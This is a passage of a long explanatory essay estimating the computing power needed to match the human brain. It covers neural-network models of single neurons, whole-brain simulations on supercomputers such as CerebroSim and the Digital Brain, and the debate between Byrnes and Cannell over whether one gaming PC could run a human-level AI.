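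Carlsmith used the March 2020 preprint, before the study appeared in a journal. He called dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions take, but he didn't treat the study as strong evidence, because it was a single result and Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network would probably be found. He acknowledged that the true amount of computation could also be higher, for example if a faithful copy needed a more detailed model of the cell.

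Carlsmith was also drawn to an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser on the project, that the tree structure of dendrites limits how much computation they add. A tree with 1,000 inputs can't have more than 1,000 places where inputs merge and undergo a non-linear step. In Carlsmith's toy example, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOP per update. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, raises that only to 1,120. Even with one branch per input, the total rises about elevenfold at most. But the example updates every input at every time step, which Carlsmith's own, smaller estimate does not. If the branches need updating every millisecond, they could raise Carlsmith's estimate by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

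### A much smaller copy

Beniaguev and colleagues released their data so that others could look for a smaller network, and Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) found one, described in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. The seven-layer network recalculates the neuron's state every millisecond from a long stretch of past input. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead carries about 20 values forward from one millisecond to the next, each fading at its own rate. A small network with one hidden layer updates these values every millisecond by combining them with the new input. With 53,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), the ELM neuron matched the accuracy of the seven-layer network, which has about 9.2 million.

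A second version, Branch-ELM, adds up the weighted inputs of neighbouring synapses, giving one total for each of 45 branches, then passes the totals to the small network. It needed 8,104 parameters, and a smaller version with 5,329 still scored 0.9915. So plain addition is nearly good enough within a branch, and the complicated part is how the branch totals combine. The fit got worse when the model ignored which synapses were neighbours, which suggests that the layout of the real branches matters.

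A classic point neuron still can't fully reproduce the cell's behavior, reaching only 0.912 when Spieler and colleagues fitted it to the same data. The compute estimates in this table assume two FLOP per parameter per millisecond, roughly what the seven-layer network uses.

| Model fitted to the rat neuron | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^20 |
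| ELM | 53,000 | 0.991 | 10^8 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | over 0.991 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 2.6 × 10^17 |
| Point neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^16 |

Branch-ELM reduces the computation more than a thousandfold, but the total is still 260 times 10^15. Much of that gap is unrelated to dendrites. Even the point neuron, which fails the test, comes to 4 × 10^16, because this method counts computation for every synapse at every millisecond. Branch-ELM needs only about six times as much computation as the point neuron, a ratio within Amodei's limit.

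Under Carlsmith's way of counting, a program could skip a synapse whenever no spike arrives. More than half of Branch-ELM's parameters are synaptic weights, so skipping them leaves about 3,600 parameters to process each millisecond, or roughly 10^17 FLOP/s for the cortex. If a machine must reproduce each neuron's spikes this precisely, it would therefore probably need computation near the top of Carlsmith's range, about a hundred times his best guess, and there is no good reason to expect it to need 10^20 FLOP/s.

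### What a network's size can measure

Beniaguev and colleagues had described the size of their network as an "upper bound" on the neuron's complexity, because their training method might have missed a smaller one. ELM showed that this bound was very loose. Branch-ELM's size is also only an upper bound, and nobody knows how much further it can be reduced. The parameter count also depends on choices unrelated to the neuron. *Parallel functional architectures* used a similar network with only four layers, but it had 31 million parameters, mainly because its time steps were 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond.

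People often restate the result as one neuron being equivalent to about 1,000 artificial ones. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the brain research centre where the study was done, gives 600 to 900. Such counts are easy to misuse in a hardware estimate, because the computation an artificial neuron requires depends on how many inputs it has. Each one in the first layer of the seven-layer network has about 45,000 inputs.

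A neuron may also do far less computation than a network needs to predict its output, just as a chip does far less than a simulation of its transistors. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a neuron's abilities more directly by teaching a pyramidal neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be much stronger evidence of the neuron's computing power than the size of any network fitted to it. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that one cortical neuron could do such a task.

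Even if a neuron is capable of all this, the brain may not use it. The simulated cell received random input spread evenly over its dendrites, and researchers can't yet record the full pattern of input to a neuron in a living brain. When Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues gave a different simulated pyramidal cell more lifelike input in 2018, adding the inputs and applying one non-linear step to the total predicted its voltage with over 90% accuracy. Predicting voltage is a weaker test than predicting each spike, but the result suggests that much of the extra complexity may normally go unused. In recordings from living animals, however, dendritic spikes occurred five to ten times as often as spikes at the cell body. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendritic ones probably do something useful. ELSC considers the question open.

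### Human neurons

All of these estimates come from a rat's neuron, and human neurons have larger and more elaborate dendrites. In layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, the dendrites of a human pyramidal cell total about 11.6 mm in length, compared with 5.5 mm in rodents, according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review. Each of these human cells receives perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses, two or three times the rodent number. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, report that a simulated human cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat's. They add that it is uncertain whether all human neurons produce NMDA spikes.

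Some human dendrites also produce a calcium spike that is strongest when the input just reaches the threshold and weakens as the input grows. A branch like this can compute exclusive-or, which means it responds to either of two inputs but not to both together. An ordinary artificial network needs a hidden layer to do this.

In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues trained the same kind of three-layer network on simulations of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells. The worse the network predicted a cell's spikes, the more complex they rated the cell, on an index from 0 (an AUC of 0.999) to 1 (an AUC of 0.9). The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of a cell's score. Giving all 24 cells rat synapses shrank the gap between the species but didn't eliminate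 it, so both the shape of the human cells and their more sharply non-linear NMDA receptors contribute to it.

The simulated human and rat cells do differ, but the difference hardly changes the hardware estimate. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues' data page, *FCI neuron TCNs* (2026), shows that the three-layer network scored above 0.992 on every human cell, slightly better than the seven-layer network did on the original rat cell, though the tests weren't identical and the newer simulations used simpler dendrites. The file sizes suggest that each network has about 15 million parameters. At two FLOP per parameter per millisecond, 16 billion of these networks would need about 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, less than twice the rat figure. Nobody has yet published a Branch-ELM fit to the human cells, which would be a better guide to how much computation they need.

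## Simulating 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer

In the past few years, two groups in China have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the one with more synapses, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation used 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes, each a computer with its own processors and memory, and sustained 24.44 PFlop/s, or 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

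That is about 24 times Carlsmith's best guess for the whole brain, but the two figures aren't comparable. Carlsmith's is for a machine that runs as fast as a real brain, whereas a simulation may take minutes to simulate one second of brain activity.

### One step of the simulation

CerebroSim uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a common kind of point neuron whose single voltage drifts back towards a resting level when no spikes arrive and resets after the neuron fires. The program moves time forward in short steps, and each step has three stages:

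1. **Update the neurons.** For each neuron, a processor calculates the new voltage from the old one, the input from synapses and some random background input, and records whether the neuron fired.
2. **Send the spikes.** Each processor sends a list of the neurons that fired to the processors that hold their targets.
3. **Deliver the spikes to synapses.** The receiving processor looks up which of its neurons each spike should reach, and adds the synaptic weight to each target's input.

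A neuron in CerebroSim has about 1,160 outgoing synapses on average, so a single spike can lead to more than a thousand additions, spread over many nodes. These take effect at different times because each connection has its own delay, which represents the time a real spike takes to travel. A typical message takes effect 76 steps after the neuron fires.

### Why the processors ran at 1% of their peak

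Each node has a peak speed of 120.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so 18,432 nodes have a combined theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. CerebroSim sustained 1.1% of that peak.

The third stage explains much of the gap. Delivering a spike takes little arithmetic, often just one addition per synapse, but the processor must first fetch the list of synapses from memory and then write to target neurons scattered across memory. The arithmetic units therefore spend most of their time waiting for data. Because most neurons are silent at any given step, it is also hard to predict which data the processor will need next.

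Sending the spikes is also inefficient, because the average message is only 357 bytes, while the network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, and each process sends messages to about 19,000 others. Feng and colleagues used the delays to reduce these problems. Most spikes aren't needed for dozens of steps, so the program bundles messages that are going the same way and sends them early, while the processors are busy with other work. The application ran 59% to 262% faster than with standard methods of group communication.

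Memory is also a limit. The whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes (2.7 × 10^15 bytes) of memory. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a long review of the field, Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues similarly estimate that a human-scale simulation needs 1 to 3 petabytes.

The other brain-sized network, the Digital Brain, ran into the same limits on different hardware. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes a simulation of 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A companion paper, *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), gives the speed of each stage. The fastest stage reached 0.15 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU, under 2% of the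 chip's peak of about 9 × 10^12. Adding up incoming spikes ran at about 0.03% of peak when neurons fired seven times a second.

These percentages show that FLOP/s is a poor measure of the hardware a brain-sized network needs, not that the network needs a hundred times more arithmetic than people thought. With the same memory and interconnect, a machine with far fewer arithmetic units might run CerebroSim nearly as fast, and one with twice the FLOP/s might be barely faster. Carlsmith assumed that a machine would have enough memory and bandwidth, but providing them is most of the engineering work for this kind of program.

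### The cost of one simulated second

The computation needed to simulate one second of brain activity is the computer's sustained rate multiplied by the slowdown factor, which is the number of seconds the computer takes to simulate that second. A simulation that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s with a slowdown factor of 50 uses 5 × 10^16 FLOP per simulated second, so a machine would have to sustain 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s to run it in real time.

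Feng and colleagues report that the computation took a little under 50 minutes, but not how many seconds of brain activity it simulated. Without that number, we can't calculate CerebroSim's slowdown factor or the FLOP it used per simulated second.

Lu and colleagues do give slowdown factors for the Digital Brain, at three average firing rates.

| Spikes per neuron per second | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|
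| 7 | 65 |
| 15 | 78.8 |
| 30 | 118.8 |

This was a large improvement on earlier work. *Digital Twin Brain* surveys earlier simulations and lists a slowdown factor of 2,481 for a network of 1.86 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, and 322 for a later network of 6 billion neurons. Part of the Digital Brain's advantage comes from its time step of 1 millisecond. Both earlier simulations used a step of 0.1 milliseconds, so they updated each neuron ten times as often. The longer step reduces accuracy. Over one simulated second, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5% from those calculated with a much finer step.

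Raising the firing rate from 7 to 30 spikes per second quadruples the number of spikes but doesn't quite double the running time, so much of the computation must happen whether or not neurons fire. Even 7 spikes per second is more than 40 times Lennie's estimate of 0.16 for the cortex.

Given the slowdown factor, there are at least three ways to calculate how much computation the Digital Brain used at 7 spikes per second, and the results differ widely.

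| What is counted | FLOP per simulated second |
|---|---|
| Everything the machine could have done in 65 seconds | 8 × 10^18 |
| The most it can have done, given the speed of its fastest stage | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| Operations in the model's equations | about 3 × 10^15 |

The last row is a rough count. Updating one neuron takes about 30 additions and multiplications, excluding random noise generation. The program does this 1,000 times per simulated second for each of 86 billion neurons, for a total of 2.6 × 10^15 operations. Spikes arrive at synapses 3.3 × 10^14 times per simulated second, which adds little at one addition each. The total is close to Carlsmith's 10^15, but this doesn't confirm his estimate, because the two should be close when both multiply the same kinds of quantities.

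People usually quote something like the first row. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the Digital Brain, Wang and Aimone (2024) observed that the simulation had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine (10^18 FLOP/s). They concluded that the largest computers were "in the ballpark" for modelling every synapse. This has held up well as a guide to the size of computer required, since LineShine has now run twice as many synapses. But a tenth of an exascale machine was the GPUs' peak capacity. They actually performed far fewer operations per second, and took over a minute to simulate each second of brain activity.

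### How much detail adds

CerebroSim and the Digital Brain both use point neurons. In 2025 a team from Japan and the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, simulated a mouse cortex in much more detail on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Their model had about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions. Each neuron was divided into hundreds of segments. According to GeekWire (2025), simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds.

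Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 PFlop/s for the Fugaku run, which used 145,728 nodes. That is about 30% of CerebroSim's 24.44 PFlop/s, for a mouse cortex with about a ten-thousandth as many neurons. If the speed and the slowdown factor of 32 describe the same run, it performed about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP per simulated second, or 2.6 × 10^10 for each of the 9 million neurons. The Digital Brain's ceiling of 1.4 × 10^17 gives at most 1.6 million per neuron.

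| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Slowdown factor | FLOP per neuron per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Detailed | up to 32 | 2.6 × 10^10 |
| Digital Brain, 7 spikes per second | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 65 | at most 1.6 × 10^6 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | not reported | not known |

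So a detailed neuron took at least 10,000 times as much computing to simulate as a point neuron. Some of that difference comes from the number of synapses, because the mouse neurons had about 2,900 each and the Digital Brain's only about 560. Per synapse, the ratio is still around 3,000.

*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of patches from 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex. The network had 24 billion synapses, nearly as many as the mouse cortex simulation, but used 4.1 million point neurons instead of the mouse simulation's 9 million detailed ones. It ran on 32 GPUs, about 15 times slower than real time. The mouse simulation needed nearly all of Fugaku and ran at about half that speed.

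At the Fugaku rate, simulating the human cortex's 16 billion neurons in real time would take 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is close to the 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s for Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network, but I would read little into the match. The first figure is for simulating the parts of each cell, while the second is for running a network trained to predict the cell's output.

The Fugaku neurons may also lack some of what made Beniaguev and colleagues' cell hard to copy. On Neulite's *Publication* page, the simulation program's makers describe them as "perisomatic" models, in which the channels that respond actively to voltage usually sit near the cell body and the branches only conduct. Adding active branches would require still more computation.

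Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that a whole macaque brain of 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku. Fitting a simulation in memory is much easier than running it at a useful speed. If the running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, one second of macaque brain activity would take about six hours to simulate.

### The planned run on JUPITER

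Golosio and colleagues, some of whom work at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, also project that their software could run a network on JUPITER, Jülich's exascale supercomputer, with 20 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. They base this on smaller runs using up to 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. At the scale they report in most detail, 1,024 GPUs hold about 230 million neurons, around a ninetieth of the number projected for JUPITER.

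For larger sizes, Golosio and colleagues used dry runs, in which four processes each built their share of a huge network as if the rest existed. These show how much memory each GPU would need and how long construction would take, but not how fast the full network would run, because no neurons fire. Dry runs therefore don't test the communication of spikes between nodes, which Golosio and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons.

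News coverage blurred the difference. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann wrote that the team had shown that a network of this size could run on JUPITER, but described the simulation itself as still in preparation. It is unclear whether the full run has taken place since.

### What CerebroSim leaves out

Feng and colleagues built their network from brain scans. They used the volume of grey matter in each small block of the brain to decide how many neurons to put there. They took the probability of a connection between two blocks from diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres. An average block of cortex contains nearly 900,000 neurons, and the scans don't show how individual neurons connect. The program therefore chose the connections at random within the limits set by the scans, and drew the synaptic weights and delays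 from bell-shaped distributions.

Nobody could have done much better, because nobody knows the wiring of a human brain. The largest piece that researchers have mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece.

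CerebroSim's synapses also never change, so the network can't learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set the learning parameters across a whole brain. If a person's knowledge of French or arithmetic lies in the pattern and strength of particular synapses, as most neuroscientists believe, CerebroSim contains nothing that corresponds to it.

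A network with random, fixed wiring also takes less memory to store. Feng and colleagues developed a method that discards the synapses and regenerates them from a random seed each time a neuron fires, with the same targets and weights. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a compressed index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method can't work for a brain that has learned something, because no short seed would reproduce its synapses. A simulation that included learning would have to store all the synapses and keep updating them.

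The network receives no sensory input and performs no task. Random background input keeps it active. Feng and colleagues compared its normal resting activity with its activity in a model of epilepsy, where firing was more irregular and clustered. They acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and functional MRI signals, which reflect neural activity indirectly through blood oxygen.

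The Digital Brain came closer to doing a task, but not very close. One of the researchers lay in a scanner and rated 30 pictures from 0 to 10 for pleasantness. Lu and colleagues used the scan to estimate what input his primary visual area had received. They fed that estimate, rather than the pictures themselves, into the same area of the model and let the activity spread. A separate statistical model then predicted his ratings from the simulated activity, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.575.

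Lu and colleagues' model also matched the brain's resting scan signals with a correlation of 0.93, but they had tuned it to those signals. They tuned it at a size of 200 million neurons and found that larger versions produced highly consistent signals. A good match with a scan is therefore not evidence that the other 85.8 billion neurons are necessary.

### What such a run can show about intelligence

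CerebroSim shows that an existing computer can store and run a network of point neurons with as many neurons as the human brain and about a third to a half as many synapses. If someone knew the right wiring, and if point neurons were detailed enough, a similar computer might run something that thinks, perhaps very slowly. Neither condition is known to hold, and simulating a bigger network won't settle either.

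Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which biological details a faithful copy requires "central" and "unresolved". The candidates include the shape of neurons, glia, particular proteins, direct electrical connections between cells, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom addressed the same uncertainty by estimating the computation needed at different levels of detail.

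Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes. An emulation needs at least nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, several types of cell, neuron models at least as detailed as point neurons, and time steps short enough to follow spikes. CerebroSim has enough neurons but lacks an accurate synapse map, and it doesn't match a brain's outputs. By these definitions, it is neither a simulation nor an emulation of a person who can talk and reason.

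Their own estimates of the computation needed differ widely. The full review puts a mouse brain at around 10^14 FLOP/s, using between 0.3 million and 4 million FLOP/s per neuron. The web summary gives 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the same brain, 50 to 100 times as much, and 10^19 FLOP/s for a human brain. Wang and Aimone expect simulations to need more computation as modellers add learning, dendrites and synapses that transmit unreliably, possibly until neurons take more computation to simulate than synapses do, but they describe this as speculation.

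Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER project, argues that size itself matters because large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". Thomas Nowotny, who works on brain simulation at the University of Sussex, commented on the same plans that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but not simulations of *the* brain. Both could be right, because a network may need to be large before some kinds of activity appear but still do nothing useful if its wiring is random.

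Even if a simulation did think, less computation might still be enough, as with the old bridge in Carlsmith's analogy.

Researchers can better test how much detail a brain model needs by studying smaller animals. They have mapped the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons, and models built on it have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. At least one of those models uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as CerebroSim does, which is some evidence that accurate wiring can make up for simple neurons, though only for simple behaviour in a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to record neural activity in individual worms, fish and flies, map the wiring and molecules of those same animals, and then test which details a model needs to predict what their neurons do. They doubt that anyone will be able to record every neuron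 in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to rely partly on extrapolation to answer the question for humans.

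## The claim that one gaming computer would be enough

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a machine could match human thinking with far less computation than a brain simulation uses. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI at human speed. He meant a PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

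Byrnes calls an AI "human-level" if it can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He assumes that researchers already know how to build such an AI and have spent about three years making it more efficient. He gives an 85% probability to a weaker claim, that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at at least a fifth of human speed.

Most forecasters expected human-level AI to need much more computing power. The median estimate from 108 people on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that an AI at human parity would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. That is about 3,600 RTX 4090s, even though Metaculus's bar for human parity was much lower than matching von Neumann.

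### From Carlsmith's sum to 10^14

Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's count of spikes arriving at synapses and argues for values at the low end of each range.

| Step | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^14 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1, probably nearer 0.1 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| **FLOP/s so far** | **10^13 to 10^17** | **10^13 to 10^14** |
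| Saving from not imitating the cells | none | about 100 times |
| **FLOP/s after the saving** | **10^13 to 10^17** | **10^11 to 10^12** |

The first two changes are reasonable, since they fit the better synapse counts and Lennie's low firing rate for the cortex.

One FLOP per spike is harder to defend. Byrnes relies on a model of pyramidal neurons in which each dendritic branch performs simple logic. In a simplified version, the branch spikes whenever any ten neighbouring synapses all receive spikes at once. A computer can check this with a few AND and OR operations, which take less than one FLOP per arriving spike. But Byrnes strongly suspects that real dendrites also do other things.

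Research on copying single neurons suggests a much higher number. Even with Branch-ELM, the smallest network that accurately predicts a rat neuron's spikes, simulating a whole cortex would take roughly 10^17 FLOP/s. A researcher known as Davidad got a similar total by assuming 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse. Either amount of computation would require about 1,200 RTX 4090s.

### The calculator and the games console

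Byrnes would answer that a machine needn't reproduce each neuron's spikes. His example resembles the simulated 6502 microprocessor. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles, or do it far more slowly by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator's chip. If researchers understood the brain's learning algorithms, they could write them for a computer chip without simulating neurons.

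In December 2025 Byrnes added an example about emulators, programs that make one computer behave like another. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 million ticks per second. One programmer tried to write a perfectly faithful emulator of it and struggled to run it at full speed on a PC a thousand times faster. But in the 1990s, less exact emulators had played the same games on PCs running at 25 million ticks per second. They needed patches for particular games and the picture wasn't always identical, but the games were recognisably the same.

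The perfect emulator therefore needed a PC about 120 times as fast as the rough emulators needed. Byrnes allows a similar factor, 100, for not simulating the neurons, though he admits he gives it "without justification". The emulators are only weak support for his figure, because the ratio for a brain may differ from the ratio for one games console. The programmers could also see on the screen whether a shortcut had spoiled the game, but researchers have no such check for a simplified neuron.

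His main claim doesn't depend on the factor of 100, because the earlier steps already bring the total down to 10^14 FLOP/s or less, roughly what the card can do. The factor is a margin for error that would offset Carlsmith's high value of 100 FLOP per spike, but not the 10^17 FLOP/s implied by Branch-ELM. Dividing that by 100 leaves 10^15 FLOP/s, or about twelve cards.

Most of the reduction in Byrnes's estimate comes from assuming that the same algorithm would need less computation on a chip. He doesn't think the brain is badly designed, but he allows a factor of about two for work an AI scientist could skip, such as processing smells, and a larger but uncertain factor because humans have hardly evolved since science began.

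### How much a brain remembers

A computer also has to store what the AI knows and read it quickly enough. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory. But Byrnes argues that the brain's useful knowledge would fit in about 10 GB.

He reached this figure by comparing the brain with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 GB, and that it holds 100 times as much knowledge of grammar, celebrities, insects and so on as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 GB. He thinks this knowledge fills at least a tenth of the cortex, so the entire cortex would hold about 10 GB. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 GB, and Byrnes suspects that even this rate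 is too high.

Byrnes's estimate implies that the brain has about a thousand synapses for every bit of knowledge. One reason might be that each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn separately how to detect an edge, whereas a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes has a less clear explanation for the rest. He suggests that synapses also do calculations, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations might need 1,000 synapses.

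One reader objected that this assumes the answer by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language requires. Byrnes replied that people's advantage over such models was in figuring out how to do unfamiliar things, which he thought depended mostly on the learning algorithm and little on stored knowledge.

Another reader changed Byrnes's mind about the 10 GB limit by mentioning Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. At about a megabyte per book, that is 9 GB of plain text. Byrnes thinks compression could reduce it to about 3 GB, but Peek had also memorised telephone directories, which are harder to compress. In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 GB.

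Byrnes says the correction makes little difference to his conclusion, but it means that a mind might no longer fit in the card's own memory. The card can hold 10 GB there and read all of it 100 times a second, but it can't hold 100 GB. If a mind needed that much, the PC would have to keep most of it in slower memory and fetch pieces as required. This could work if most memories lie dormant until something prompts them, as he believes. People often fail to notice that a painting resembles a drawing they once saw until a friend mentions the drawing, which suggests that the brain doesn't search everything it knows for each thought.

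### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the physical limits of brains and computers, accepts Byrnes's figure of 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses each second. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he argues that a graphics card still couldn't handle them.

A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. Cortical neurons connect to a small fraction of their neighbours, so a full grid of their connections would have at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses, and most entries would be zero. Updating 10^15 entries 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s.

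A program could skip the zeros, but the card's memory bandwidth would then limit its speed. When a card processes many inputs together, it can fetch a synaptic weight once and use it for all of them. A single mind uses each weight only once per fetch, so each operation requires reading about one byte from memory. At 10^14 operations per second, that is 10^14 bytes per second. The RTX 4090 supplies 10^12, so Cannell concludes that one mind would need 100 cards.

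*Brain Efficiency* estimates that running a brain-sized circuit would take about 1,000 graphics cards, because a 2021 card had enough computing power but less than a thousandth of the memory. Those 1,000 cards could run about 1,000 copies at the same time, so the average could still be one card per mind, but nobody could run a single mind on one card. This matters to Byrnes because he worries that governments couldn't control an AI that runs on a gaming PC. People had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by the time he wrote, and a cluster of 1,000 cards is much easier to find than a single gaming PC.

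Compression would greatly reduce the memory traffic, but Cannell argues that using the compressed knowledge takes more computation. A compact neural network has to run all its parameters to answer any question, while a larger store can work like an index and retrieve only the relevant entry. He thinks the brain takes the second approach, using many synapses to save computation.

Byrnes replied that if this were so, the brain should do much more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process one step of text and adjust its parameters. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and concepts, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought, ten times as much. Cannell recalculated GPT-3's figure as about 8 × 10^11 and put the brain's between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12, which makes them roughly equal.

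Neither version settles the argument. GPT-3 produces one word or part of a word per step, and there is no good reason to equate such a step with a human thought. Cannell's point about memory traffic is stronger because it relies on a known property of the card, but it applies only if an AI must read something like 10^14 separate weights. Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly after Cannell criticised a draft. He later wrote that memory traffic might be "a huge constraint after all", though he still mostly expects it not to be.

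### Whether the brain is already efficient

Cannell also argues that brains are close to the physical limits for computers of their kind, which would leave engineers little room to do better. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that sending signals reliably along the brain's wiring takes at least about 1 watt. A synapse that multiplies with 8-bit precision must move about 100,000 charged particles, which adds 0.1 to 1 watt across the brain. He puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, which would be within roughly a factor of ten of the minimum.

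Physicists consulted for Carlsmith's project thought the brain was much further from the theoretical limits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to move a single bit along its axon. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel says the signal to kick your leg uses far more energy than its information content requires. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies directly to Cannell. Much of the dispute is over which limit to use. Cannell counts the energy lost in ordinary wiring as unavoidable, while Wolpert and Riedel compare the brain with Landauer's much lower minimum for erasing a bit.

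Even if Cannell is right about the physics, his argument doesn't refute Byrnes's claim. A brain could use almost the least possible energy for each operation and still perform many operations that a better program would skip. *Brain Efficiency* explicitly sets aside the question of how well suited the brain's learned algorithms are to important tasks. Byrnes's claim also doesn't require the PC to be as energy-efficient as a brain. He calculates that if a chip used 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts, the electricity would cost about $2 an hour.

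A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a post about a contest to check Cannell's claims, raised an objection that applies to both Cannell and Byrnes. The commenter considers it meaningless to compare FLOP/s with a count of events at synapses, because FLOP/s measures the performance of a whole computer. Byrnes's calculation depends on such a comparison, since it counts each event as one FLOP.

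### Byrnes's own doubts

Byrnes lists several ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that the brain uses some principle that saves an enormous amount of computation, and that researchers will fail to discover it and use bigger computers instead. He ranks problems nobody has thought of second. His argument about memory could also be flawed, in which case an AI might need 10 to 100 terabytes. Or researchers might find a method that works but is needlessly complicated, and take years to notice that a small part of it would be enough. He thinks this last possibility is unlikely.

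If he is wrong, the most likely reason is that people never find the program, even though a gaming PC is powerful enough to run it. The 75% figure therefore depends partly on how good researchers will be at improving algorithms, which we can't predict by counting synapses.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he extended the claim to training, saying that something like one gaming card would be enough to train the AI from scratch as well as run it. He expects this AI to work on different principles from large language models, so measurements of the computing power needed to run those models don't test his claim directly.

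The claim about training needs stronger assumptions. At 10^14 FLOP/s, twenty years of human experience comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 24 years. If the brain's algorithm can run at 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, the time drops to between nine days and three months. The training claim therefore depends largely on the factor of 100 that was only a safety margin for running the AI.

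### Yudkowsky's 286

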